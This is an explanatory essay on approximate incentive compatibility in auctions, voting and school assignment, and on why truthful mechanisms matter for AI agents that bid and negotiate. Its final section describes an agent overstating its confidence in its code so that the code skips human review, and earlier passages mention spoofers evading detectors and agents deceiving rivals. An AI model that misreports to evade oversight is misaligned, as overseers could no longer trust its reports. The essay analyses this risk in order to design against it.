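# Approximate incentive compatibility as a safety property of mechanisms used by AI agents

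## Mechanisms, private information and truthful reporting

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules for a group decision when each member privately holds part of the information. An auctioneer does not know what a painting is worth to each bidder, and an election official does not know how each voter ranks the candidates. Both have to ask, and people may do better by answering falsely. A mechanism is a set of rules that determines an outcome, and often payments, from the participants' reports. It is truthful, or incentive compatible, if no participant can gain by misreporting its private information, and approximately incentive compatible if no participant can gain more than a small amount by doing so. Both terms describe the rules, not the participants' honesty. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility in 1972, according to *Popular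 information*, a background text on the 2007 Nobel prize in economics.

Economists built the theory for human bidders, voters and traders. It now matters for AI safety because software agents have begun to deal with one another on behalf of different people, and each agent knows things the others do not. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists such information asymmetries among seven factors that can lead groups of AI agents to fail, for instance through deception or conflict. It adds that agents aligned with their own users can still come into conflict when those users want different things.

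### One item, two bidders

Suppose a seller has one item and two bidders want it. Each bidder's value, the most it would pay, is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each bidder knows its own value but not the other's.

The bidder's value is its *type*, the general term for a participant's private information. An AI agent's type can also include its capabilities and beliefs. The bid is the bidder's *report*. The *outcome* is who gets the item, and the *payment* is what each bidder pays. A bidder's *utility* is its value minus its payment if it wins, and zero if it loses.

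Auctions that give the item to the highest bidder have two standard payment rules. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a second-price auction it pays the second-highest bid. Garg gives an example in *Networks and Markets* with bids of 10, 15 and 12. The bidder at 15 wins under either rule but pays 15 under the first and 12 under the second.

In the second-price auction a bidder can do no better than bid its value. Call the value *v* and the rival's bid *B*.

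- If *v* is above *B*, a truthful bid wins and earns *v* − *B*. Any other bid above *B* earns exactly the same, because the price is *B* regardless. A bid below *B* loses the item and earns nothing.
- If *v* is below *B*, a truthful bid loses and earns zero. The only way to change that is to bid above *B*, and then the bidder wins an item at a price higher than its worth.
- If *v* equals *B*, winning and losing both earn zero.

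In a second-price auction, a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what it pays, so bidding below its value saves no money. In a first-price auction, the bid determines both. A truthful winner pays its full value and gains nothing, so any lower bid that still wins would be better. The table gives the utility of a bidder whose value is 0.6.

| Its bid | Second-price, rival bids 0.4 | Second-price, rival bids 0.7 | First-price, rival bids 0.4 | First-price, rival bids 0.7 |
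|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.6 (truthful) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

In a first-price auction, a lower bid raises the profit from winning but reduces the chance of winning, so how far a bidder should shade its bid depends on what the rival does. Suppose the rival bids half its value. Its bids are then spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and a bid of *x* in that range wins with probability 2*x*. The expected utility is (*v* − *x*) · 2*x*, or 2*vx* − 2*x*². Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, set the derivative, 2*v* − 4*x*, to zero and get *x* = *v*/2. Bidding half one's value is therefore the best reply to a rival who does the same, so the two strategies form an equilibrium, in which neither bidder gains by changing its own strategy alone.

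Truthful bidding doesn't reduce the seller's average revenue here. The higher of the two values averages 2/3 and the lower 1/3, so the first-price seller collects half of 2/3 on average, and the second-price seller also collects 1/3. The second-price rule's incentive guarantee covers only the bidders, who must trust the seller not to invent a second-highest bid just under the winner's. Garg calls an auction credible if it needs no such trust, and notes that no one-shot sealed auction is both credible and truthful in the strong sense of the second-price rule.

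### Truthful against any reports, or only on average

Write *u*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ; *r*ᵢ, *r*₋ᵢ) for the utility of participant *i* when its type is *t*ᵢ, its report is *r*ᵢ and everyone else's reports are *r*₋ᵢ. A mechanism is **strategyproof** if

*u*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ; *t*ᵢ, *r*₋ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ; *r*ᵢ, *r*₋ᵢ)

for every participant, every true type, every possible false report and every set of reports by the others. The second-price auction passes, as the three cases above show. In a lecture on the subject, Shah puts the condition from the participant's side: telling the truth is best for me even if I know what the others are doing.

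The weaker property replaces "every set of reports" with an average. A mechanism is **Bayesian incentive compatible** if

E[*u*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ; *t*ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ) | *t*ᵢ] ≥ E[*u*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ; *r*ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ) | *t*ᵢ]

for every participant, true type and false report. The expectation runs over the other participants' types, given one's own, and assumes that the others report truthfully.

A small change to the first-price auction makes it Bayesian incentive compatible but not strategyproof. Each bidder reports its value, the higher report wins the item, and the winner pays half of what it reported. Against a truthful rival, a report of *r* wins with probability *r* and earns (*v* − *r*/2) · *r* on average, which is highest at *r* = *v*, so the auction is Bayesian incentive compatible. It is not strategyproof because a bidder with value 0.8 who learns that its rival has reported 0.5 can report 0.51, pay about 0.26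 and earn 0.54, instead of the 0.40 it would earn by reporting truthfully. The bidder can also gain without knowing the rival's exact report. If it knows only that the rival's value never exceeds 0.5, it earns more by reporting 0.5 than by reporting 0.8.

The main objection to the Bayesian property in *Approximate Strategyproofness* (Lubin and Parkes, 2012) is that it holds only if the designer's beliefs about the participants' preferences are accurate. Lubin and Parkes also list several advantages of strategyproofness that the weaker property lacks. Participants need not guess what others will do, and an analyst can treat the reports as true preferences and use them as data. Fairness has also mattered in practice. Officials who changed how their city assigned pupils to high schools cited the end of gaming by families as a significant benefit.

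### The revelation principle

According to the revelation principle, for any outcome that a mechanism achieves in equilibrium, there is a truthful mechanism that asks participants for their types and achieves the same outcome in equilibrium. A designer who insists on truthful rules therefore doesn't give up any outcome that other rules could achieve in equilibrium. This includes the outcomes of first-price auctions, which are common even though nobody bids truthfully in them.

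The proof starts with any mechanism and an equilibrium of it, in which each participant follows a strategy that turns its type into a message. It then constructs a new mechanism that asks participants for their types, computes the message each strategy would have produced, and applies the old rules to those messages. If a participant could gain by lying to the new mechanism, it could have gained by departing from its strategy in the old one, which contradicts the assumption that the strategies were an equilibrium. The half-price auction applies this construction to the first-price auction by doing the halving for the bidders.

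Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, and several economists independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium in the following years. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits Roger Myerson with its most general form. The principle makes searches manageable, because a designer who wants to know whether any rules could achieve a goal needs to check only the truthful ones. However, it guarantees only that truth-telling is *an* equilibrium of the truthful mechanism, which may also have other equilibria with worse results.

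### Why exact truthfulness is often unavailable

The revelation principle also gives impossibility results their reach: if no truthful mechanism can do a job, no mechanism can do it in equilibrium.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to deterministic voting rules that pick one winner from three or more alternatives, where voters may hold any ranking and each alternative can win under some set of votes. The only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. Plurality voting, for example, can reward a dishonest vote. Suppose two voters favour A, two favour B, and a fifth ranks C first, B second and A last, with ties broken alphabetically. If everyone votes honestly, A and B tie and A wins. If the fifth voter votes for B instead, B wins, which that voter prefers to A.

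Restricting the range of possible preferences can restore truthfulness. Lubin and Parkes give the example of a town choosing where to put a fire station on a single road, when each resident wants it as close as possible to a favourite spot. Choosing the median of the reported spots is strategyproof, because a resident who misreports either leaves the median unchanged or moves it further from their favourite spot. A designer would have to establish whether AI agents' preferences have this kind of structure.

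In two-sided trade, a seller owns an item that a buyer may want, and each knows only its own value for the item. If the ranges of possible values overlap, neither side can be sure a trade is worthwhile. By the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, no mechanism can then do all three of the following: secure every worthwhile trade, leave both sides willing to take part, and run without an outside subsidy. This remains true even if the mechanism only has to be Bayesian incentive compatible rather than strategyproof.

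Suppose again that both values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A designer could adapt the second-price idea by having the buyer pay the seller's reported value and the seller receive the buyer's reported value. Both would then report truthfully, and every worthwhile trade would happen. But each trade would need an outside subsidy equal to the whole gain from that trade. If the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller's is 0.5, for example, the buyer pays 0.5, the seller receives 0.8, and the subsidy is 0.3. The best mechanism that needs no subsidy lets the two trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter. It captures 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84 percent.

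**Computation.** The second-price auction extends to many items through the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which picks the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each participant the loss its presence causes the others. VCG is strategyproof, provided it finds the best allocation. With 30 items there are over a billion bundles a bidder might want, and in general no known algorithm finds the best allocation quickly as the number of items grows. An auctioneer can use a fast method that gets close, but the proof of strategyproofness then usually no longer holds, because a bidder may gain from a false report that leads the method to an allocation the bidder prefers. Lubin and Parkes cite problems where strategyproofness provably conflicts with fast approximation. In one, choosing a set of public projects for a group, no fast strategyproof mechanism can guarantee even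 a fixed fraction of the best result.

Most mechanisms in use are not exactly strategyproof. Lubin and Parkes give the examples of search advertising auctions, US Treasury debt auctions, and school systems that start from a strategyproof matching rule but lose the property by limiting how many schools a family may list. They also note that a mechanism fails the definition if even one participant can gain slightly by misreporting on one occasion. An approximate standard allows gains of up to ε, but someone must first specify how to measure the gain.

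### Where AI agents already bid and trade

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced AI agents as relatively rare, though some were already trading assets worth millions of dollars. In September 2026, the brokerage Robinhood began offering trading agents, built on OpenAI and Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). A customer can tell an agent in plain English to buy $200 of a stock or to run a strategy overnight, and can cap the size of trades or require approval for each one. By Robinhood's count, customers had already opened more than 150,000 accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical tool, and agents were transacting on its platform nearly 30 million times a day.

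Advertising is closer to the textbook case because ad space is often sold by auction. *Explaining algorithmic* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a model uses signals such as the viewer's device and location to estimate what a single showing of an advertisement is worth, then sets the bid. According to *Explaining ARTF* (Rijo, 2026), a newer industry standard lets a company place its software, such as a buyer's pricing model, directly inside another company's auction system. Agents that plan whole campaigns are less autonomous. They can check what space is available and negotiate a price, but according to *Explaining agentic AI* (Rijo, 2026), they still stop before payment.

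Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week market in December 2025 in which copies of its model Claude bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees. The agents interviewed their users about prices beforehand, then made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, with no human involvement and no set negotiation protocol. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model obtained $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Participants rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had made them. A small pilot among colleagues is weak evidence about markets in general, but it shows that the result of free-form bargaining can depend on an agent's skill as well as its user's preferences, and that people who get worse deals may not notice.

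The technical standards for such dealings do not address incentives. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in 2025, is a common format that lets agents from different makers find one another and hand over work. More than 150 organisations support it. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) describes shopping and merchant agents that use A2A to discuss products and prices, and a separate protocol to authorise payment. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the standard to four objects: a task, a message, the finished product of a task and a card that describes an agent. Everything else is transport detail, and neither agent can see the other's model, memory or plans.

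Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, conclude that neither A2A nor the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, makes a negotiation efficient or strategyproof. They propose adding a layer that checks messages against the rules of a chosen bargaining or auction protocol before delivery. As A2A stands, a merchant's agent can prove its identity with a signed card and then send a valid message that misstates the lowest price it would accept.

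## Measuring how much a participant can gain by lying

A merchant's agent that overstates the lowest price it would accept may gain a lot, a little or nothing, depending on the buyer it meets. To call a mechanism approximately truthful, someone has to reduce all those cases to one number. The building block is the gain from lying in a single case, which economists also call regret. If the participants' true types are *t* = (*t*ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ), participant *i*'s gain from lying is

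*g*ᵢ(*t*) = max over *r*ᵢ of [*u*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ; *r*ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ; *t*ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ)],

the utility of the best possible report minus the utility of the true one. (Sometimes no single report is best, as when a bidder wants to bid just above its rival. The maximum is then the limit that reports can approach.) The gain can't be negative, because the truth is one of the reports on offer. It is zero for every participant in every case exactly when the mechanism is strategyproof.

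### What the participant knows and what the designer assumes

Lubin and Parkes classify the ways of combining cases by whether the participant knows the others' reports when it chooses its lie, and by whether the designer looks for the worst case or averages over a probability distribution of types.

Ex post measures assume that a participant knows every report and can choose its lie accordingly. The strictest is the worst-case ex post gain, the largest value of *g*ᵢ(*t*) over all possible types of all participants. The expected ex post gain is less strict. It is calculated by averaging *g*ᵢ over the others' types for each of the participant's own possible types, then taking the largest of these averages.

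In the interim view, the participant knows its own type but only the odds on everyone else's, so it must settle on a single lie and accept the result whatever the others report. Interim gain is

max over *t*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ of E[*u*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ; *r*ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ; *t*ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ) | *t*ᵢ].

A lie chosen with full knowledge does at least as well as one chosen without it. Interim gain therefore never exceeds expected ex post gain under the same distribution, which in turn is at most the worst-case ex post gain.

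Ex ante gain is evaluated before the participant learns its own type. The participant chooses a plan that assigns a report to each type it might have, and the measure also averages over those types. A developer who writes one bidding strategy for an agent that will serve many customers is in roughly this position.

### Five numbers for one auction

In the earlier first-price auction between two bidders with uniformly distributed values, suppose the rival bids its true value *B*. A bidder with value *v* earns nothing by bidding truthfully, so anything it earns by lying is a gain. If it knows *B* and *B* is below *v*, it can bid slightly above *B* and gain almost *v* − *B*. If *B* is above *v*, it cannot gain by lying.

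The gain is largest when *v* is 1 and *B* is 0, where it reaches 1. Averaging over *B* for a fixed *v* gives *v*²/2, which is at most 1/2. A bidder who doesn't know *B* and bids *x* wins with probability *x*, so it earns (*v* − *x*) · *x* on average. The best bid is *x* = *v*/2, for a gain of *v*²/4, which is at most 1/4. Averaged over the bidder's own value as well, *v*²/2 becomes 1/6 and *v*²/4 becomes 1/12, because *v*² averages 1/3.

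| Measure | What the bidder knows when it lies | How the designer combines cases | Gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case ex post | Own value and rival's bid | Worst pair of values | 1 |
| Expected ex post | Own value and rival's bid | Worst own value, average over rival's | 1/2 |
| Interim | Own value only | Worst own value, average over rival's | 1/4 |
| Average ex post | Own value and rival's bid | Average over both values | 1/6 |
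| Ex ante | Own value only, following a plan made earlier | Average over both values | 1/12 |

The four smaller numbers depend on the uniform distribution. Lubin and Parkes describe an intermediate approach for designers who don't trust their forecasts, in which the designer assumes that participants' types are independent draws from one distribution but searches for the distribution that makes lying most profitable. Here, the rival's value would almost always be close to zero under that distribution. A bidder with value 1 could then bid close to zero and nearly always win, so its interim gain would rise from 1/4 to almost 1.

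The interim figure also depends on the assumption that the rival bids honestly. If the rival bids half its value instead, a bidder with value 1 can win for certain by bidding 1/2, and its gain from lying doubles to 1/2. The worst-case ex post figure doesn't depend on this assumption, because it covers every bid the rival could make.

Other measures capture how often a participant can gain by lying, rather than how much. In this auction the winner could always have paid less, so each bidder has a 1/2 chance of a profitable lie. A designer can also report percentiles of the ex post gain, which here are about 0.29 at the 75th and 0.68 at the 95th. Lubin and Parkes see percentiles as a possible compromise between assuming that participants know everything and working out their best lie under uncertainty, though they note that no theory yet connects the two.

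They also suggest measuring the gain from a very small lie, which suits repeated auctions where bidders adjust their bids a little at a time in response to results. The winner of a first-price auction saves a cent by bidding a cent less, while the winner of a second-price auction saves nothing unless the top two bids were almost equal. Bidding software that learns by small adjustments would therefore drift away from truthful bids in a first-price auction but would have almost no incentive to do so in a second-price auction.

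### The unit of measurement

All five numbers in the table are fractions of the item's highest possible value. If that value is $10,000, the interim gain of 1/4 is $2,500.

Without money, the gain from lying has no natural unit. In the plurality vote described earlier, the fifth voter ranked C above B above A and could change the winner from A to B by lying. If that voter's utility is 1 for C and 0 for A, the ranking allows any utility in between for B, so the gain from this lie could be 0.01 or 0.99. Lubin and Parkes point out that the worst-case measure is useless here because, whenever a voting rule is not strategyproof, some utilities consistent with the rankings push the worst-case gain to 1.

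Schummer (1999), in *Almost-dominant Strategy Implementation*, measures the gain from lying in units of goods instead of utility. When two people divide two goods, a rule passes with tolerances ε₁ and ε₂ if neither person can lie to get a bundle they prefer both to their truthful bundle plus ε₁ of the first good and to their truthful bundle plus ε₂ of the second. Amounts of goods are easier to interpret than numbers on an arbitrary utility scale, but someone still has to decide how much of each good is negligible.

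"ε-truthful" has no definite meaning until the designer specifies the measure and the unit. For example, the two-bidder first-price auction is 0.1-truthful ex ante but not even 0.9-truthful in the worst case.

Whether a given ε is small enough depends on how much gain would make lying worthwhile. Schummer assumes that people with little to gain from a lie won't bother, and offers three reasons: finding out about the others may be expensive, working out a good lie may take effort, and people may value honesty for its own sake. Lubin and Parkes turn this into a test by comparing the gain with a cost *C* of manipulation. Software could considerably weaken the first two reasons. A family choosing schools may not have time to study the matching algorithm, but a program can try thousands of reports on a copy of it.

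### Approximate optimisation in VCG auctions

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is strategyproof only if it finds the best allocation, which can take too long. Its payment rule shows how much a participant could gain from lying if the mechanism uses a faster search. If *x*\* is the allocation with the highest total reported value, participant *i* pays

*p*ᵢ = *W*₋ᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v*ⱼ(*x*\*),

where *v*ⱼ(*x*\*) is participant *j*'s reported value for the allocation and *W*₋ᵢ is the highest total the others could reach without *i*. Subtracting the payment from *i*'s own value leaves

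*v*ᵢ(*x*\*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v*ⱼ(*x*\*) − *W*₋ᵢ.

The first two terms add up to the total value of the allocation, and *i*'s report cannot change the third. Participant *i* therefore wants the mechanism to find the allocation with the highest total value, counting *i*'s true value, and a truthful report leads the mechanism to find it.

If the exact search is replaced with a fast algorithm that guarantees only a fraction α of the highest total, *W*\*, then the total measured with *i*'s true value is at least α*W*\* after a truthful report. After a lie it is at most *W*\*, because no allocation does better. The gain from lying is therefore at most (1 − α)*W*\*.

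*Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement under Approximate VCG Mechanisms* (Shao, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for software agents that trade electricity between homes with solar panels or batteries. Such a market may have to clear every 5 to 60 seconds on devices with little computing power. The paper gives a much smaller bound on the gain from lying, (1 − α)*C*, where *C* is the most any one participant contributes to the total.

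That bound does not hold in general. Suppose the best allocation is worth 1 to one participant and 100 to the others, so *W*\* is 101. If the participant reports truthfully, an algorithm that guarantees 90 percent of *W*\* might choose an allocation worth 91 in total, leaving the others with 90. The participant then pays 100 − 90 = 10 for something worth 1 to it. If it exaggerates slightly, the algorithm might choose the best allocation, and the participant pays nothing. It gains 10 by lying, which is just within the (1 − α)*W*\* bound of 10.1 but about a hundred times the bound of Shao and colleagues. They use their bound to set a fine for lying. If the operator caught every lie, their formula would set the fine at a little over 0.1, far too little to deter this one.

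### Trading truthfulness for revenue or fairness

Designers may also accept a positive ε to gain something else, such as revenue. *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balseiro, Besbes and Castro, 2021) works out how much extra revenue a positive ε can bring a seller who faces one buyer and doesn't know the buyer's value. If the buyer always takes its best option, posting a fixed price maximizes the seller's expected revenue. For a value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best price is 1/2 and the expected revenue is 1/4.

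Suppose instead that the buyer will tell the truth as long as it could gain no more than ε by lying. The seller's extra revenue depends on how fast revenue falls as a posted price moves away from the best one. If revenue falls roughly as the *k*th power of that distance, the extra revenue is of order ε^(*k*/(2*k* − 1)), up to a possible logarithmic factor. In the ordinary smooth case, which includes the uniform one, *k* is 2 and the extra revenue is of order ε^(2/3). For ε = 0.001 that is about 0.01, ignoring constant factors, or ten times ε. An older argument by Noam Nisan shows that the extra revenue is at most of order ε^(1/2) for any distribution of values.

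The seller's extra revenue can exceed ε because the tolerances add up. A high-value buyer must not gain more than ε by posing as a somewhat lower-value buyer, that buyer must not gain more than ε by posing as one with a still lower value, and so on. To exploit this, the seller has to randomise, for example by selling with a probability between 0 and 1. Without randomisation, the extra revenue is only of order ε.

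Balseiro and colleagues assume that a buyer with several nearly optimal reports picks the one that suits the seller. A buyer's agent programmed to take every available gain would instead pick the report that is best for the buyer, so the calculated revenue would be wrong.

When a mechanism assigns goods without payments, incentive compatibility usually trades off against fairness. Schummer shows that when two people with linear preferences divide two goods, an efficient and strategyproof rule must always give everything to the same person. If the rule may allow even a tiny gain from lying, measured in the first good, that person still receives almost all of the first good, but the division of the second can vary freely. This freedom does not disappear as the permitted gain approaches zero.

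Truthfulness can also conflict with efficiency and fairness when many people are assigned many goods. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi, 2025) compares mechanisms for assigning bundles such as university timetables. Letting people choose in a random order is strategyproof, but it can give them lotteries over bundles that they would all exchange for other lotteries, and some may prefer another person's lottery to their own. The mechanisms in the comparison that avoid both problems are only approximately truthful, and only in large markets.

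*Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova, 2026) presents another mechanism for such problems, including the assignment of packages of computing resources. The designer first describes a reference population by the share of each type and the resources available per person. The designer then finds an assignment for that population that is efficient and free of envy, meaning nobody prefers another type's lottery. For the actual population, the mechanism maximises a fixed weighted sum of the utilities people report. If several assignments tie, it picks the one closest to the reference population's assignment.

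The result is always efficient with respect to the reports. The gain from lying is at most ε if the population is large enough and the reported types and resources are close enough to the reference. This guarantee is ex post, so it doesn't require the other participants to be truthful. But it applies only near a population that the designer specified in advance.

### Large markets

When no single person's report affects which lottery the mechanism offers each type, a person who lies can only get another type's lottery. If nobody prefers another type's lottery to their own, nobody gains by lying.

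Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish turned this idea into a standard called strategyproofness in the large. Participants' types are drawn independently from a distribution that gives every type some probability. A mechanism meets the standard if, for every such distribution and every ε above zero, the interim gain from lying falls below ε once there are enough participants. Lubin and Parkes report that uniform-price auctions, where all winners pay the same price, meet this standard. Pay-your-bid auctions fail because a winner who bids above the going price can save money by bidding less, however many others take part.

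The standard averages over the others' reports, so it can hide a large gain that occurs only in rare cases. Pai and Roth (2018), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, describe a group whose members each prefer either the beach or the mountains but also like company. A mountain lover gets utility 10 if everyone goes to the mountains and 5 if everyone goes to the beach, and beach lovers have the reverse preferences. A perverse rule sends everyone to the beach if fewer than half report that they prefer it, and to the mountains otherwise. If the number of beach reports is one short of the threshold, a mountain lover who claims to prefer the beach sends everyone to the mountains and gains 5.

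With 101 people whose preferences are like fair coin flips, a mountain lover is in this position about 8 percent of the time, so the interim gain is about 0.4. With 10,001 people, it is about 0.04. The worst-case ex post gain is 5 in both cases, and a participant who learned the count beforehand could get all of it.

Nguyen and colleagues raise a different objection, that a market can be strategyproof in the large even if, at every finite size, each participant could gain by lying in some circumstances. They propose uniform strategyproofness, which requires the probability that truth-telling is best for all participants, whatever the others report, to approach 1 as the market grows. Their mechanism achieves this by rounding the overall mix of reports to a point on a randomly placed grid before it sets prices. One person's lie then changes the prices only if it causes the mix to round to a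 different point. A coarser grid makes that rarer but the assignment less efficient. Uniform strategyproofness limits how often participants can gain by lying, but it doesn't limit the size of the gain.

### Noise and differential privacy

The beach rule fails because one report can push the count across the threshold and reverse the outcome for everyone. With random noise added to the count, a single report could only change the probability of each outcome.

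Differential privacy, a standard for protecting individuals' data, gives this idea a precise form. A randomised mechanism *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of reports *r* and *r*′ that differ in one person's report, and for every non-negative utility function *u*,

E[*u*(*M*(*r*))] ≤ e^ε · E[*u*(*M*(*r*′))].

Pai and Roth credit Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar with observing that a differentially private mechanism is also approximately truthful. To prove this, suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the privacy parameter ε is at most 1. Let *T* be a participant's expected utility from telling the truth and *L* its expected utility from a lie, with the others' reports held fixed. Both expectations are only over the mechanism's own randomness.

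- Privacy gives *L* ≤ e^ε · *T*.
- For ε between 0 and 1, e^ε ≤ 1 + 2ε, so *L* ≤ *T* + 2ε*T*.
- Since *T* is at most 1, *L* ≤ *T* + 2ε.

A participant can therefore gain at most 2ε by lying, on average over the mechanism's own random choices, whatever the others report. The same inequality implies that every other report is also nearly optimal, and a weaker form of it holds for groups of participants.

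Pai and Roth apply the result to a seller of software, which costs nothing to copy. Each of *n* buyers reports a value between 0 and 1, and the seller sets one price for all of them. The mechanism draws this price at random instead of taking the one with the highest revenue. The probability of drawing a price is proportional to e^(ε*R*/2), where *R* is the revenue that price would raise. At ε = 0.1, a price that raises 10 more than another is about 1.65 times as likely to be drawn. One buyer's report changes *R* by at most 1 at any price, so it barely changes each price's probability.

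With high probability, revenue falls short of the revenue from the best fixed price by an amount of order log(*n*)/ε. The exactly truthful mechanism that Pai and Roth use for comparison guarantees a shortfall of at most order √*n*. For a million buyers and ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the two shortfalls are about 140 and 1,000. In return for the smaller shortfall, the seller accepts that a buyer might gain up to 0.2 by lying, a fifth of the highest possible value. That limit uses 1 + 2ε as a loose upper bound on e^ε, and using e^0.1 − 1 directly lowers it to about 0.105.

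## The argument that a truthful mechanism makes AI systems safer

The usual safety case for truthful rules, which give AI agents little reason to lie, rests on four benefits. The rules protect people whose agents are less skilled, give agents less reason to study and deceive one another, let overseers use agents' reports as evidence, and avoid rewarding lies during training. Each benefit faces a serious objection.

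### Protection for the less skilled

Suppose the auction has two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. One is a person who bids her true value, and the other is an AI agent that knows this and bids to maximise its own profit.

In a first-price auction, the person who bids truthfully earns nothing, and the agent's best reply is to bid half its value. In a second-price auction, the agent also bids truthfully. The person then wins half the time and makes an average profit of 1/3 when she wins, so her expected profit is 1/6.

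| Average result | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| Person's profit | 0 | 1/6 |
| AI agent's profit | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Seller's revenue | 13/24 | 1/3 |
| Total | 5/8 | 2/3 |

The person's loss in the first-price auction goes to the seller rather than the agent, who would also prefer the second-price rule. Total surplus is lower under the first-price rule because a quarter of the time the agent bids too low and loses to a person who values the item less. If the person had an equally good agent, both sides would bid half their values and she would expect 1/6 in the first-price auction too, so strategic skill is worth 1/6 to her there and nothing in the second-price auction.

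School admissions show a similar effect without money. Until 2005, Boston filled each school first with pupils who had ranked it first, then gave any remaining seats to pupils who had ranked it second, and so on. A family that missed out on its first choice could find its second choice already full. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) reports signs in the city's records that some parents considered this risk when ranking schools and others did not. Nearly 20 percent of pupils listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two choices, and 27 percent of those pupils got no school on their list.

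*Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) models a city in which sincere families rank schools honestly and sophisticated families submit whatever ranking serves them best. In equilibrium, sincere pupils lose their priority to sophisticated ones at every school they do not rank first. In one example, three pupils compete for three schools with one seat each. The sincere pupil has the highest priority at her second choice, but she first applies to her first choice and loses to a rival with higher priority there. By then the other rival has taken the seat at her second choice by ranking it first, so she ends up at her last choice. Boston replaced this rule with deferred acceptance, which is strategyproof for pupils. Schools then assign seats only provisionally until the process ends, and the sincere pupil gets her second choice. The leader of a parents' group that advised its members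 on strategy opposed the change.

Pathak and Sönmez assume that each school ranks all its applicants strictly, but real schools often put many pupils in the same priority class and break ties by lottery. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2018), in *Playing on a Level Field*, prove that in large markets with such ties, many sincere pupils do better under Boston's old rule than under deferred acceptance, while many others do worse.

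A sincere pupil can do better under the old rule than under deferred acceptance. Suppose three pupils all prefer school A to B and B to C, and each school has one seat and breaks ties by lottery. Two of the pupils value A at 1 and B at 0.1, the third values A at 1 and B at 0.9, and all three value C at 0. Under deferred acceptance, each pupil is equally likely to get each school, so the first two have an expected value of about 0.37 each. Under the old rule, the third pupil ranks B first to be safe. The other two can then rank the schools honestly and each have an even chance of getting A, for an expected value of 0.5.

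A sincere pupil can also keep rivals away from a popular school, but only if they know she is sincere and so expect her to rank it first. Babaioff and colleagues point out that, with the rivals' beliefs held fixed, being sophisticated is never worse than being sincere. Truthful rules therefore guarantee that skill in reporting gives no advantage, but they don't guarantee that every unskilled participant does better than under some other rule. Other kinds of skill can still help. An agent that estimates an item's value more accurately has an advantage even in a second-price auction.

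### Less reason to study and deceive rivals

Agents that benefit from knowing one another's plans have a reason to gather information about them and to misrepresent their own. Hammond and colleagues call information a strategic asset and give the example of spoofing, in which a trader places misleading orders to influence prices. They cite research that found a spoofer could adapt to evade successively better detectors, although disguising the spoofing made it less effective.

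Under a strategyproof mechanism, an agent doesn't need to predict other agents' reports. Lubin and Parkes add that it doesn't need to revise its own report when others change theirs. This would save a good deal of effort in markets where software agents constantly adjust to one another. Bayesian incentive compatibility provides much less of this benefit, because an agent can still gain from learning the others' reports.

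Even in a strategyproof mechanism, an agent may gain by deceiving the other participants. In a second-price auction, an agent with a value of 0.6 earns 0.2 against a rival's bid of 0.4. If it first persuades the rival that the item is defective and worth 0.1, it earns 0.5. The definition of strategyproofness doesn't cover this lie, because it takes each participant's type as given.

A designer could ban messages between bidders before the sale, or claim the benefit only for goods whose value to each bidder does not depend on information other bidders could share. A ban is hard to enforce among agents that already exchange messages through standards such as A2A.

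### Reports as evidence for overseers

If an agent had no reason to falsify its reports, an overseer could read them to learn what the agent prefers, believes or can do. Under Boston's old school-assignment rule, researchers could not tell whether a given family's ranking showed what it really wanted. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* suggests that if people could trust an AI system to be honest, they might also use it to supervise or design other models.

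Acting on a report gives the agent a new reason to distort it. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) analyses this problem for an agent whose report affects both its score and whether it gets approval. Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.8 that its code has no serious faults. Its score is 1 minus the squared difference between the probability it states and the eventual finding (1 for sound code, 0 for faulty code). The agent's expected score is highest when it states its true belief, 0.8. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

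Now the overseer announces that code with a stated probability of at least 0.9 can skip human review. Stating 0.9 lowers the agent's expected payment by (0.9 − 0.8)², or 0.01. If skipping review is worth more than 0.01 to the agent, it will lie.

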